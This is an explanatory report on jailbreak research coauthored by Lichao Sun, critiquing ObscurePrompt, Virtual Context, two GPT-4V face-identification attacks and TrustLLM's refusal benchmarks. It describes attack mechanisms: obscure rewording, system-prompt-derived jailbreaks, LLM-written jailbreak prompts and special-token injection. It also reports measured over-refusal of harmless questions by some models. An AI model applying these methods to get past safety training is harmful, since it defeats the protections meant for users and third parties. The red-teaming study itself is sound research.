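# Lichao Sun's coauthored research on jailbreaking large language models, including ObscurePrompt

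## What is a jailbreak, and which papers on it did Lichao Sun coauthor?

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to answer a request its developers trained it to refuse. Language models are programs that learn from vast amounts of text, and they run chatbots such as ChatGPT. Lichao Sun, a computer scientist at Lehigh University in Pennsylvania, coauthored several papers between 2023 and 2025 that test how well these models' safety training resists jailbreaks. In one of them, *ObscurePrompt* (2024), Huang, Tang and colleagues argue that safety training is fragile when a request is worded obscurely. The other papers cover models that accept images, the hidden markers that structure a conversation, and the trustworthiness of language models in general.

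### How safety training produces refusals

A language model first learns by predicting the next word across an enormous body of text. It picks up grammar and facts, but also much that its developers don't want it to repeat. Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) point out in *Jailbreaking GPT-4V via Self-Adversarial Attacks with System Prompts* that multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, may reproduce harmful and private material because the internet data they learn from contains it. At this stage the model has no particular tendency to refuse a dangerous question, and it continues the text in whatever way its training makes likely.

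Developers then give the model a second, much smaller round of training, called fine-tuning. In supervised fine-tuning, people write example conversations, some of which pair a harmful request with a polite refusal, and the model learns to imitate them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare alternative replies to the same request. Developers train a second model to predict which reply the raters will prefer, then use its scores to train the first model further. If raters reliably prefer a refusal to a harmful answer, refusals score well and become more frequent. Either method is called "safety training" when it is used to teach a model to refuse harmful requests.

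This process teaches the model a tendency to refuse certain requests, which it generalises to new requests from the examples in its training. Some companies add separate filters, but the model has no code that compares a request with a list of forbidden topics. Safety training also does not necessarily erase what the model learned in the first round of training. Whether the model refuses therefore depends on whether the wording of the request triggers the tendency learned in fine-tuning, and a jailbreak is an attempt to word the request so that it does not.

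### Why researchers build jailbreaks

The term "jailbreaking" first referred to removing a manufacturer's software restrictions from a smartphone, according to the survey *Exploring Vulnerabilities and Protections in Large Language Models* (2024). In *Can Large Language Models Automatically Jailbreak GPT-4V?*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2024) use a more formal definition from earlier work by Alexander Wei and colleagues. Under this definition, an attacker starts with a prompt P that asks for restricted behaviour and submits a modified prompt P′, hoping for an on-topic response to P. If the model doesn't refuse but says nothing useful to the attacker, the attacker hasn't obtained what the jailbreak was meant to elicit.

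Individual users and researchers wrote the first jailbreaks by trial and error. Programs now do much of this work. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026), a paper on defences, describes the move from handwritten prompts to automated search, in which software or a second language model proposes prompts, observes the replies and tries again. The paper gives this automation as a reason to design defences specifically against it.

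Academic researchers attack models, a practice called red-teaming, for much the same reason that security firms try to break into their clients' networks. The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign (2025) describes how Haohan Wang and Haibo Jin develop jailbreaks and try them on language models to find weak points and make the safeguards more robust. *Recent Advances in Attack and Defense Approaches of Large Language Models* (2024), another survey, gives the same rationale, that developers can better fortify a model once they understand where and how its protections fail. It also reports that better safety measures had not removed the threat by 2024. Publishing an attack makes it available to people with bad intentions too, so the case for publishing depends on defenders making better use of it.

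### How the papers measure an attack

The standard measure is the attack success rate, which Huang and colleagues define as a simple proportion:

attack success rate = number of successful attacks ÷ number of all attacks

An attacker who gets past the model's refusal in 50 of 200 attempts has a success rate of 25%. The rate depends on which attempts count as successes, and Sun's coauthors judged this differently from paper to paper.

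Huang and colleagues used keyword matching, a method from earlier attack papers in which a program searches each reply for stock refusal phrases and counts the attack as a success if it finds none. In the 2023 study of GPT-4V, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images, the restricted task was to identify real people in photographs. Wu and colleagues counted any reply that gave a human name as a success, even if the name was wrong. They recorded correct identifications separately as the recognition success rate, and explicit refusals as the defence success rate. The shares of successful attacks and refusals need not add up to 100%, since a model can reply with neither a name nor a refusal. For the 2024 study of the same model, Wu and colleagues kept the main definition of success and had another version of GPT-4 judge the replies.

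Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2024) object in *Virtual Context* that yes-or-no tests of this sort measure whether a reply is harmful but not how harmful it is. They report a harm score alongside the attack success rate and also check whether the reply opens in an affirmative tone.

Papers can also differ in what they count as one attack. *ObscurePrompt* counts several prompts built from the same harmful request as a single attack, which succeeds if any of them works. This is a reasonable model of a persistent attacker, who would be unlikely to stop after one refusal, but it produces higher success rates than a test that allows only one try. For both reasons, an attack success rate means little unless the test of success is stated with it, and rates from different papers are rarely comparable.

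Researchers also distinguish attacks by how much access they need. A black-box attacker sees only the model's inputs and outputs, like any customer of a commercial chatbot. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and can calculate how a small change to the input would alter the reply. White-box access is easy to get for models whose developers publish the parameters, such as Meta's Llama series, but Huang and colleagues call it impractical for proprietary models. The two categories overlap in practice, because an attacker can develop a prompt on an open model and then try it on a closed one.

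All four papers that Sun coauthored specifically on jailbreaks present their attacks as black-box, which makes them relevant to any model with a public interface. Zhou and colleagues, however, assume that the attacker also knows one detail of how the target model formats its conversations, which they concede is harder to find out for a closed model than for an open one. The teams also don't always agree on which attacks are black-box. Huang and colleagues list AutoDAN, an earlier automated attack that several of the papers discuss, as a white-box method, while Zhou and colleagues use a variant of it as an example of a black-box one.

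### Unfamiliar inputs and the AdvBench requests

Out-of-distribution input is text unlike the data used in a model's initial training or in its safety training. Initial training covers a large part of the written internet, while safety fine-tuning uses a far smaller and more uniform set of examples. A model may therefore be able to interpret a sentence in an unusual style even if nothing in its safety training resembles it. *Recent Advances in Attack and Defense Approaches of Large Language Models* describes a 2023 finding that harmful requests in languages with little training data could get past GPT-4's safeguards. Huang and colleagues make a similar argument about style within a single language. In their view, work on safety training has concentrated on standard datasets and neglected text outside them.

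To compare attacks, researchers need a common set of harmful requests. The usual choice became AdvBench, which Andy Zou and colleagues released in 2023 along with their own attack. It contains 520 short requests that a safety-trained model should refuse. *ObscurePrompt*, by Huang and colleagues, uses AdvBench but gives its size as 521, a negligible difference. Zhou and colleagues randomly sampled 104 AdvBench requests and added 100 from another collection, MaliciousInstruct, to cover a wider range of harmful intentions. The two GPT-4V studies required photographs, so they used sets of celebrity portraits instead.

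### Lichao Sun and the papers

Sun completed a computer science doctorate under Philip S. Yu at the University of Illinois at Chicago in 2020 and now leads the Lehigh AI Research Lab. The lab lists trustworthy AI first among its themes, meaning the robustness, fairness, privacy and safety of AI systems. It also works on medical AI and on federated learning, a way of training one model on data that stays with many separate owners. OpenAI, whose models are among the targets in all four jailbreak papers, gave Sun an award under its Researcher Access Program in 2024. Jailbreaks are a small part of Sun's output, as CSAuthors, a computer science bibliography, lists at least 252 papers by Sun between 2016 and 2025.

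Six of those papers bear on jailbreaks, four of them directly:

- November 2023: in the first GPT-4V study, Wu and colleagues asked whether a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before the user's message, can serve as raw material for a jailbreak, and whether a better one can serve as a defence.
- January 2024: in *TrustLLM*, a large team asked how trustworthy language models are, with safety as one dimension alongside others such as truthfulness, fairness and privacy.
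- June 2024: in *ObscurePrompt*, Huang and colleagues asked whether obscure wording weakens a model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.
- June 2024: in *Virtual Context*, Zhou and colleagues asked whether the reserved markers that separate a user's text from a model's reply are a security weakness. The paper came out that November in the Findings of EMNLP 2024, a companion volume to a leading conference on language processing, as *Virtual Context Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks with Special Token Injection*.
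- July 2024: in the second GPT-4V study, Wu and colleagues asked whether language models can write and improve jailbreaks for GPT-4V with little human help.
- February 2025: in *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models*, another large team asked what trustworthiness should mean for generative models, including those that produce images, and how to assess it.

Sun's place in the author lists varies. He is last author of both GPT-4V studies and *Virtual Context*, the position that computer scientists usually give to a senior researcher who supervised the work. Yuanwei Wu is first author of the GPT-4V studies, and Yuqi Zhou is first author of *Virtual Context*. Wu and Xiang Li, another author of the GPT-4V studies, were visiting students at Lehigh at the time. Pan Zhou of Huazhong University of Science and Technology in Wuhan also coauthored all three papers.

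*ObscurePrompt* came from a different group. Its first author, Yue Huang of the University of Notre Dame, shares equal credit with Jingyu Tang and Dongping Chen, both of Huazhong. Xiangliang Zhang, also of Notre Dame, is the corresponding author. Sun is the sixth of seven authors and the only one from Lehigh. The groups overlap, since Huang is also second author of the July 2024 GPT-4V study. Each paper's claims are its team's, so coauthorship doesn't show what Sun personally thinks about the prospects of safety training.

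*ObscurePrompt* first appeared in June 2024 with the subtitle "Jailbreaking Large Language Models via Obscure Input". In January 2025 the team released a revised version under a new title and added Philip S. Yu, Sun's former supervisor, as an author. A short paper followed in November 2025 at CIKM, a conference on information and knowledge management, as *Jailbreaking LLMs Through Alignment Vulnerabilities in Out-of-Distribution Settings*. The new title describes a general weakness of safety training on unfamiliar text rather than a single technique, which is a broader claim and needs more evidence.

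The CIKM paper appears to be Sun's most recent on jailbreaks. The CSAuthors bibliography, which runs to October 2025, lists no other paper from that year with jailbreaking in its title. Sun's other attack papers from 2025 concern the related problems of backdoors, where an attacker tampers with a model so that it misbehaves when triggered; data poisoning, where an attacker corrupts the material that a system learns from or looks up; and prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in text that a model will later process. For 2026, the *Lichao Sun* page of the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language processing, lists *SafeAgent*, a paper on defence. In it, Xueyang Zhou and colleagues, with Sun as last author, generate artificial risk scenarios to make AI agents safer. Both listings are incomplete, since the Anthology leaves out most conferences outside its field and the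 CSAuthors page omits the July 2024 GPT-4V study, so a later jailbreak paper could exist.

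## Does obscure wording weaken a model's safety training?

*ObscurePrompt* starts from the observation that a model's safety training covers much less text than its initial training, or pretraining. Huang and colleagues infer that a model may answer a harmful request if the wording is familiar from pretraining but not from safety training. Their attack combines a harmful request with known jailbreak techniques, then uses GPT-4 to reword the result in obscure language.

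In 2023, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt had already described this weakness in *Jailbroken* as mismatched generalisation, in which safety training fails to carry over to an area where the model is otherwise capable. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) gives the same explanation and adds that safety training tends to overfit to the patterns in its limited data. Wei and colleagues also described a second kind of failure, competing objectives, in which a prompt sets the model's abilities, such as following instructions, against its safety training. The obscure wording in *ObscurePrompt* should exploit mismatched generalisation, while the borrowed techniques mostly exploit competing objectives by pressing the model to comply, so either could explain a successful attack.

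### A formula with two readings

Huang and colleagues treat a model's response r to an input x as a mixture of two readings of x. In the harmless reading, z+, the input is an ordinary request, and in the harmful reading, z−, it is one the model should refuse.

P(r | x) = P(r | x, z+) × P(z+ | x) + P(r | x, z−) × P(z− | x)

P(z+ | x) and P(z− | x) are the probabilities of the two readings and add up to 1. The other two factors are the probabilities of a particular response under each reading. The team calls the separation between the readings the ethical boundary. According to the team, a jailbreak works by moving probability from the harmful reading to the harmless one.

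In a hypothetical example, a model refuses every request it classifies as harmful and answers all others. If it has a 95% chance of classifying a given request as harmful, it answers that request 5% of the time. If obscure wording lowers that chance to 60%, it answers 40% of the time. The attacker then succeeds eight times as often, even though the model still classifies the request as harmful more often than not.

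The same 40% could arise in another way. The harmful reading might keep its probability of 0.95 while the borrowed techniques get the model to answer about 37% of the requests it reads as harmful (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.37 ≈ 0.40). In that case the ethical boundary would be intact and the model would be answering anyway. Success rates alone can't distinguish the two cases, which is why the team also looked inside a model. (The paper's expanded version of the formula has a slip in its notation: both terms assume a harmful input, even the one for the harmless reading.)

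### The internal states of Llama2-7b

Huang and colleagues compared how Llama2-7b, a small open model from Meta, processes harmless requests, harmful requests, and harmful requests combined with jailbreak techniques, each in plain and in obscure wording. For each prompt, the model's top layer produces a long list of numbers. The team reduced each list to two coordinates with principal component analysis, which keeps as much of the variation between the lists as possible, and plotted each prompt as a point.

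Plain harmful and plain harmless requests formed clearly separate clusters. Some obscured requests landed far from both, but most of the harmful ones stayed with their plain counterparts, and the team acknowledges that obscure wording alone did not significantly affect the model's ability to recognise harm. Harmful requests with added jailbreak techniques lay further from the harmful cluster, and the obscured versions of those lay furthest away.

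At most, then, the plot suggests that obscurity strengthens other techniques. Even this is doubtful, because the group of points furthest away included only prompts that had already worked in the team's experiments. If a model's internal states are at all related to whether it refuses, prompts it answered will tend to sit apart from prompts it refuses, whatever their wording. A fairer test would have included the obscured prompts that failed.

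A prompt can also be far from the harmful cluster without being close to the harmless one. A long prompt full of extra instructions might be far from a one-line request simply because it is a different kind of text. The team does not quantify the shift and plots only one model.

### Success rates on seven models

The main experiment ran the attack on AdvBench requests against seven models. It compared *ObscurePrompt* with three earlier attacks: GCG and AutoDAN, which are white-box, and DeepInception, which is black-box. The 2024 version of the paper gives these attack success rates, where the number in an open model's name is its size in billions of parameters:

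| Model | ObscurePrompt | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7b | 93.7% | 97.3% |
| Llama2-7b | 66.6% | 60.8% |
| Llama2-70b | 50.8% | 12.3% |
| Llama3-8b | 31.1% | 17.5% |
| Llama3-70b | 25.5% | 1.3% |
| ChatGPT | 89.3% | 70.2% |
| GPT-4 | 27.0% | 23.2% |

In the January 2025 version the best rival does better on two of these models, with 15.1% on Llama2-70b and 25.3% on GPT-4.

Huang and colleagues state that their method significantly outperforms all baselines. It leads on six of the seven models, but every rival beats it on Vicuna-7b. On GPT-4, its lead over the best rival in the later version is only 1.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance in a test with about 520 requests. The lead on Llama2-70b is large. Huang and colleagues report it as about 38%, which is the percentage-point gap over DeepInception, and the gap over the stronger rival is about 36 points.

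Some of ObscurePrompt's wide margins reflect how few methods it was compared with. The team didn't run GCG or AutoDAN on the two 70-billion-parameter models because of the computing power required, and neither white-box method can attack ChatGPT or GPT-4 directly. In the 2024 version of the paper, DeepInception was therefore the only other method tested on four of the seven models.

ObscurePrompt also contradicts its own figures when it states that success rates are significantly higher for larger models. The rate falls from 66.6% to 50.8% from the smaller to the larger Llama2 model, and from 31.1% to 25.5% for the two Llama3 models. This is probably a drafting error, as the heading of the same passage calls larger models more robust. In an appendix, the team reports that the attack worked on Vicuna-7b every time when it used five prompts and every jailbreak technique. The main comparison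 also used five prompts but gives 93.7%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

### Five tries and a missing comparison

In the table, an attack counts as successful if any of five prompts worked. If each prompt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^5. A method whose prompts each work 10% of the time could therefore have a reported success rate of 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%.

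Extra tries help an attacker, but less than the formula implies, because real tries are not independent. A model that refuses a request in one wording is likely to refuse it in another. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) sent five models 370 harmful requests, each in five wordings. Depending on the model, 12% to 28% of the requests drew at least one unsafe reply. If the outcomes had been independent, the range would have been 26% to 58%.

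A fair comparison gives every method the same number of tries, because an unequal number can be very misleading. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) revisits an earlier study that reported a 31% success rate for 160 unaltered requests on the chat version of Llama2-7b, with one try each. When Chouldechova and colleagues allowed 50 tries per request, at a setting that makes replies more random, the rate rose to 83% without any jailbreak. Many of the requests were fairly innocuous, but the increase came from repetition.

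Huang and colleagues describe the five-prompt rule only for their own method. They found that its success rate on GPT-4 rose steadily as the number of prompts went from one to five. If the best rival method had only one try, *ObscurePrompt* would probably lose its narrow lead on GPT-4 once both had the same number of tries. Its much larger lead on Llama2-70b is harder to attribute to the extra prompts.

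It matters more for the hypothesis that neither version of the paper reports success rates for the same prompts in plain wording, with the same techniques and number of tries. Readers therefore can't tell how much of the 50.8% success rate on Llama2-70b comes from obscurity. When the team tested paraphrasing as a defence, plainer rewording usually lowered the success rate, which indirectly supports the hypothesis. But the choice of technique clearly mattered too. One borrowed technique alone reached 97.9% on ChatGPT and 35.1% on GPT-4, while all four together reached 86.3% and 29.0%.

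*Obscure but Effective*, a 2026 conference paper on a related attack, reports that classical Chinese, which is concise and obscure, can partly bypass safety training when software optimises the prompts. In *What Drives Dialectal Jailbreaks?*, Xu (2026) extended that attack to Shanghainese and Cantonese and tested the effect of language separately from that of the optimised strategies, using 50 AdvBench requests against GPT-4o and DeepSeek-Reasoner. Unoptimised requests in English, Mandarin or a dialect succeeded at most 8% of the time, while optimised prompts succeeded 98% to 100% of the time, even in standard Mandarin.

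Extra tries don't account for all of that gap, because a set of strategies with no dialect or cultural content reached the same level with little more than one query per request. Xu concludes that unusual language is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a high success rate. With rates already near 100%, however, the experiment could not detect any further boost from dialect, and obscure English may behave differently from Shanghainese. The experiment does show that an attack combining unusual language with jailbreak strategies can owe nearly all its success to the strategies. *ObscurePrompt* also combines the two and doesn't rule out that explanation.

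### What keyword scoring counts as success

All the *ObscurePrompt* figures depend on keyword matching. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses a version that counts an attack as failed if the reply contains any of 30 refusal phrases, is an error or blocking message, or has fewer than ten characters. Keyword matching costs almost nothing to run, so researchers can apply it to hundreds of thousands of replies, and it always classifies the same reply the same way.

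In the January 2025 version, Huang and colleagues report that their keyword-matching verdicts agreed with human labels 95% to 97% of the time. This is good evidence that keyword matching detects refusals, but the 3% to 5% disagreement rate is larger than ObscurePrompt's lead over the best rival on GPT-4.

Keyword matching counts any reply without a refusal phrase as a successful attack, even if the reply is of no use to an attacker. Huang and colleagues concede that less capable models struggle to understand obscure text, so even a successful jailbreak of such a model produces nothing useful. Keyword matching can also count a reply that redirects the request. One GPT-4 reply that the paper presents as a success warns against illegal use and then outlines a tool for finding and fixing security weaknesses.

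Other researchers have since measured how large this problem can be. For *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected GPT-4o mini's replies to a range of jailbreaks and removed those with refusal phrases. A keyword test would count nearly all of the 330 they kept as successes. But *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) reports that human annotators accepted only 73 of them, or 22%, as complete answers to the original question. The set deliberately contains hard cases, so 22% is not an estimate for *ObscurePrompt*.

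*JailMeter* applied the same strict standard to 11 published attacks, and some scored well below their originally reported scores. These were typically attacks that restate or rework the request, which can change its meaning so that the model answers a different question. *ObscurePrompt* rewords every request, so its reported scores could be too high for the same reason.

Keyword methods can also undercount unsafe replies. A keyword detector that Zhou, Yao and colleagues tried flagged fewer than 1% of replies as unsafe, while their main judge, a language model checked against human labels, flagged 8% to 13% on average.

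Better evaluators now exist. Mu compared six of them on two sets of human-labelled replies. The most accurate was JADES, from 2025, which splits a harmful request into sub-questions and scores the reply on each. It mistook 5.8% of failed attacks for successes on one set and 3.9% on the other. Even a good evaluator can distort a comparison if it makes different kinds of mistakes on the systems being compared. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which half of all attacks succeed on each of two systems. A judge that is right 80% of the time on both can still measure success rates of 60% and 46%, because it makes more false alarms on one system and misses more real successes on the other. The 95% to 97% agreement therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison between *ObscurePrompt* and other attacks, particularly if obscure prompts draw more confused replies.

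### Unusual wording in newer models

Later studies have found that safety training still generalises poorly to unfamiliar text, though the size of the effect varies greatly. The cleanest evidence comes from translation, because researchers can change only the language of a request. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) reports a test of 572 harmful requests in each of 14 languages on three open models. In Yoruba, a West African language, Llama3.1-8B complied with 82.9% of the requests and Qwen2.5-7B with 74.9%. This is what the hypothesis predicts for a language that safety training has barely covered. Xu's translated requests, however, rarely worked on GPT-4o or DeepSeek-Reasoner, so unfamiliar language doesn't jailbreak every model.

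Milder changes in wording have mixed effects. Zhou, Yao and colleagues made 20 comparisons between a reworded set of requests and the original, and found a statistically significant rise in unsafe replies in only one and a fall in five. But depending on the model, 5% to 13% of individual requests drew a safe reply in the original wording and an unsafe one in at least one other. In a parallel test with harmless requests, 6% to 18% went from answered to refused. Rewording made these models less predictable in both directions, which is different from weakening their safety training in general.

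Studies of literary style report much larger effects. *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (2025) found that putting requests into verse reduced refusals in every model family tested, by a few percentage points to more than sixty. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, April 2026) tested 31 frontier models. Direct harmful requests succeeded 3.8% of the time, and versions rewritten in scholarly and literary styles succeeded between 36.8% and 64.7% of the time. Three language models judged the replies by majority vote, a stronger test than keyword matching. The rewritten requests succeeded 16.7% of the time with Anthropic's models and more than 65% of the time with those of several other developers.

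These rewrites also give the model an elaborate interpretation task, so they mix unfamiliar style with competing objectives, much as *ObscurePrompt* does. They show that frontier models in 2026 were still far better at refusing blunt requests than disguised ones, but not how much of the difference is due to style.

*Playing the Fool*, a 2025 paper on text and images, offers evidence closer to the proposed mechanism. It reports that making harmful inputs less like the safety training data made models, including GPT-4, more uncertain about whether the intent was malicious. In the formula, this corresponds to a lower probability for the harmful reading.

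If narrow safety training is the cause, broader safety training should help. In *LLMs know their vulnerabilities*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this with a different kind of unfamiliar input from obscure wording, conversations that approach a harmful subject gradually through related topics. Models fine-tuned on such conversations resisted attacks significantly better but were somewhat less useful.

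## What do the other papers show about where safety training fails?

*ObscurePrompt* attributes jailbreaks largely to unfamiliar wording. Sun's other attack papers propose different causes, including leaked system prompts and the markers that structure a conversation. Their targets were GPT-4V, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and open models from 2023. These models are all several generations old, so the attacks' success rates are a poor guide to current models, though the proposed causes could still apply.

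### Getting GPT-4V to name people

OpenAI trained GPT-4V to refuse to identify real people in photographs, even celebrities. In the 2023 study, Wu and colleagues obtained the model's confidential system prompt and had GPT-4V itself rework it into a jailbreak. They tried the results on 100 celebrity photographs in three languages, first as the model wrote them and then after editing them by hand. These are the attack success rates:

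| Method | English | Chinese | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Standard attack | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Automated method | 59% | 5% | 0% |
| Automated method plus manual editing | 99% | 82% | 54% |

These figures overstate the threat to privacy because any human name counted as a success, even a wrong one. After manual editing, GPT-4V gave the correct name for 95% of the photographs in English, 65% in Chinese and 31% in Thai. More than 40% of the names it gave in Thai were wrong.

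The team's explanation is that a model is easier to manipulate with its own system prompt than with text from outside. When they tested this by withholding the system prompt, the automated method found no working jailbreak within two rounds. With the system prompt, it found one within two rounds 27% of the time according to one passage of the paper and 39% according to another. The result is hard to judge because Wu and colleagues don't report how many times they ran the method without the system prompt. If the true rate were 27% with or without it, ten runs would all fail only 4% of the time, but five would all fail 21% of the time.

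The experiment also can't show that the prompt has to be the model's own, because another detailed description of the model's rules might have worked as well. The 99% figure doesn't measure how much the system prompt contributed, either. The standard attack combined two known jailbreak techniques and failed. The manual edits used the same two and at least one more, which the team didn't try without the text derived from the system prompt.

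The low rates in Chinese and Thai are only weak evidence against the idea that unfamiliar text weakens safety training, which probably contains far less Thai than English. The team developed its jailbreaks in English and then translated them, so the jailbreaks may have lost their effect in translation. The direct requests are a better test, and GPT-4V refused all of them in all three languages. For this one task, its safety training did carry over to Thai.

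### Language models as jailbreak writers

In the 2024 follow-up, Wu and colleagues automated the search by having GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 write jailbreak prompts and improve on earlier ones that had worked against GPT-4V. The abstract gives an attack success rate of over 95.3%, but the main results are much lower. The team tried 50 of its successful prompts on photographs of 17 celebrities from each of three countries. GPT-4V gave a name 76% of the time for the Americans, 32% for the Chinese and 21% for the Thais. The highest rate for any American or Chinese celebrity was 92%. The abstract's 95.3% may be the score of a single prompt that succeeded 61 times out of 64, because the team tested its first promising prompts 64 times each.

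Even the 76% is partly due to prompt selection. The team kept only prompts that had produced the correct name in at least 70% of trials on American celebrities, so a high average for Americans was almost guaranteed.

The Chinese and Thai celebrities are a better test of whether the prompts work on new faces, but a low rate of correct names can also mean that GPT-4V didn't recognise the person. It never correctly named six of the 17 Chinese celebrities, yet it named Jackie Chan, who is also a Hollywood star, correctly 90% of the time. The team suspects a bias in the training data. The gap between countries is therefore not good evidence of a difference in safety training.

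Most of the generated prompts failed. When GPT-4 wrote them with the team's best template, 58% never produced a correct name and about 9% produced one in more than 70% of trials. When GPT-3.5 wrote them, the figures were 78% and 4%. These failure rates are probably somewhat too high, because the team abandoned any prompt that failed in its first five trials, and a prompt that works one time in five has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). An attacker can also reuse a prompt that works, so a high failure rate slows the attack but doesn't prevent it.

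The team also tested an earlier kind of attack that makes small changes to the image instead of the text. On ten celebrities from each country, it succeeded less often than the generated prompts for Americans (33% against 76%) and Chinese (20% against 32%), but slightly more often for Thais (16% against 15%). The paper nonetheless states that the team's method did better on both of its measures.

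In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the model writing the prompts sometimes mistakenly produced text that was not a jailbreak. When the team added standard jailbreak techniques to this text, the result was incoherent but still had a high success rate. The team suggests that safety training uses mostly coherent text, so a model may still produce harmful content when the input is incoherent. This would be another case of mismatched generalisation.

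They did not test this idea, which would require comparing coherent and incoherent versions of the same prompt, and they give no success rate for the incoherent prompts. The added techniques alone got GPT-4V to give a name for American celebrities only 4% of the time, so the confused text probably helped, but its content or length could have been the reason rather than its incoherence.

### Text that a model mistakes for its own

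A chatbot's model receives a conversation as one continuous text, divided by reserved markers. In *Virtual Context*, Zhou and colleagues exploit these markers to make a model treat part of the user's message as something it has already written. They added this method to four existing attacks: GCG, AutoDAN, DeepInception and PAIR, in which a second language model revises a prompt in response to the target's replies. The targets were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Vicuna-13b, Mixtral and Llama2-70b. Averaged over the five models, the attack success rates were:

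| Existing attack | Alone | With Virtual Context | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 10.4% | 65.4% | +55.0 |
| AutoDAN | 37.5% | 74.6% | +37.1 |
| DeepInception | 55.8% | 73.9% | +18.0 |
| PAIR | 29.4% | 68.9% | +39.5 |

The mean gain is 37 points, which the abstract rounds to about 40%. The method also raised the success rate of plain harmful requests, made without any of the four attacks, by 53 points on average. Part of the gain for GCG is due to a weak baseline, because GCG normally tailors a prompt to one model, but the team developed its GCG prompts on Llama2 and reused them on the other models.

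Success rates fell in two of the 20 combinations of attack and model. DeepInception's rate dropped from 89.8% to 67.3% on GPT-3.5 and from 76.9% to 59.8% on Vicuna-13b. Zhou and colleagues suggest that its long prompts distract the model from the marker. A higher success rate also didn't always come with a higher harm score. For AutoDAN on Vicuna-13b, the success rate rose from 47% to 52%, while the average harm score, on a scale from 1 to 5, fell from 4.16 to 2.11.

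If a model treats the user's text as its own, its reply should continue in the affirmative tone the attacker set up. The team checked how replies opened, and the results for Llama2-70b fit the explanation well. Depending on the attack, 71% to 100% of its replies opened as predicted, compared with at most 11% without the method.

The results for GPT-4 fit much less well. With three of the four attacks, no more than 7% of its replies opened as predicted, yet success rates rose by 56 to 74 points. OpenAI doesn't publish the details of GPT-4's format, so the team used markers from the much older GPT-2 and couldn't confirm that they were compatible. The increase may therefore have come from the wording that accompanies the marker. The main comparison doesn't test that wording without the marker, so it can't separate their effects.

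### Refusal rates across many models

In *TrustLLM*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested 16 models on the same set of known attacks, whereas attack papers usually report how often a new method works on a few chosen models. They collected more than 46,000 prompts from 13 types of attack and randomly selected 100 of each type. Half of these asked about harmful behaviour, and the other half told the model to write toxic text. A small classifier then labelled each reply as a refusal or not. The machine learning conference ICML published the work in 2024 as a position paper titled *Position: TrustLLM*.

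The table gives results for ten of the 16 models. The last column comes from a separate test with harmless questions, where a good model should score close to zero.

| Model | Jailbreak prompts refused | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-70b | 97.4% | 31.5% |
| Llama2-13b | 95.9% | 55.0% |
| ERNIE | 94.9% | 38.5% |
| GPT-4 | 91.4% | 8.5% |
| ChatGPT | 89.8% | 15.0% |
| WizardLM-13b | 86.5% | 6.0% |
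| Mistral-7b | 59.0% | 46.0% |
| Vicuna-33b | 58.5% | 3.5% |
| PaLM 2 | 48.6% | 37.7% |
| Baichuan-13b | 25.0% | 19.0% |

Proprietary models mostly did well, but Google's PaLM 2 did worse than most open models. The open Llama2 models were among the best. Size made little difference within the Vicuna family, where the 7-billion-parameter model refused 59.6% of the jailbreak prompts, about as many as the 33-billion-parameter one.

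GPT-4 refused 91.4% of the jailbreak prompts in *TrustLLM*, while the attack papers report high success rates, probably because they used different attacks. Sun and colleagues left out translation and the automated attacks that search for an effective prompt, and most of the 13 types they kept are simple additions to a request. In a separate test, GPT-4 refused 92.4% of direct harmful requests, which suggests that the jailbreaks had little effect on it, although the two tests used different requests. A high refusal rate in *TrustLLM* therefore shows that a model resists simple, well-known jailbreaks, but not that it would resist an attacker who keeps adjusting a prompt until it works.

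A year later, Huang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models*, ran a similar test on newer models. Fixed test sets lose their value once developers have trained on them, so the team used software to generate new prompts covering 45 unsafe topics. They used Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, to judge the replies. OpenAI's o1 models and the Claude and Gemini series refused more than 90% of the jailbreak prompts, while Mixtral-8x7B, an open model, refused only about 60%. The team suggests that external filters may partly explain why proprietary models did better. If so, these refusal rates measure a company's whole service rather than safety training alone.

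Refusal rates also varied by attack, and were considerably lower for invented scenarios and *ObscurePrompt* than for the two techniques that made up the standard attack in the 2023 GPT-4V study. This is evidence that *ObscurePrompt* still had some effect on models newer than its original targets, but it isn't independent, because Yue Huang is first author of both papers and Sun is a coauthor of both. The refusal rates also measure the attack as a whole, so they don't show how much the obscure wording contributed.

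The team separately tested ten models that accept images, using different attacks from those in the GPT-4V studies. GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4V, scored 97.2 out of 100 for safety. The other models scored from 43.0 (GLM-4V-Plus) to 99.9 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet), so some image models still had weak protection while others had almost none of the failures tested for.

### Models that refuse harmless requests

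A model could resist every jailbreak by refusing everything, so a refusal rate means little unless the model also answers harmless requests. Sun and colleagues tested whether models do so with 200 questions from XSTest, a set of harmless questions that often contain alarming words, such as "kill" in a question about closing a computer program. Llama2-13b refused more than half of the 200 questions.

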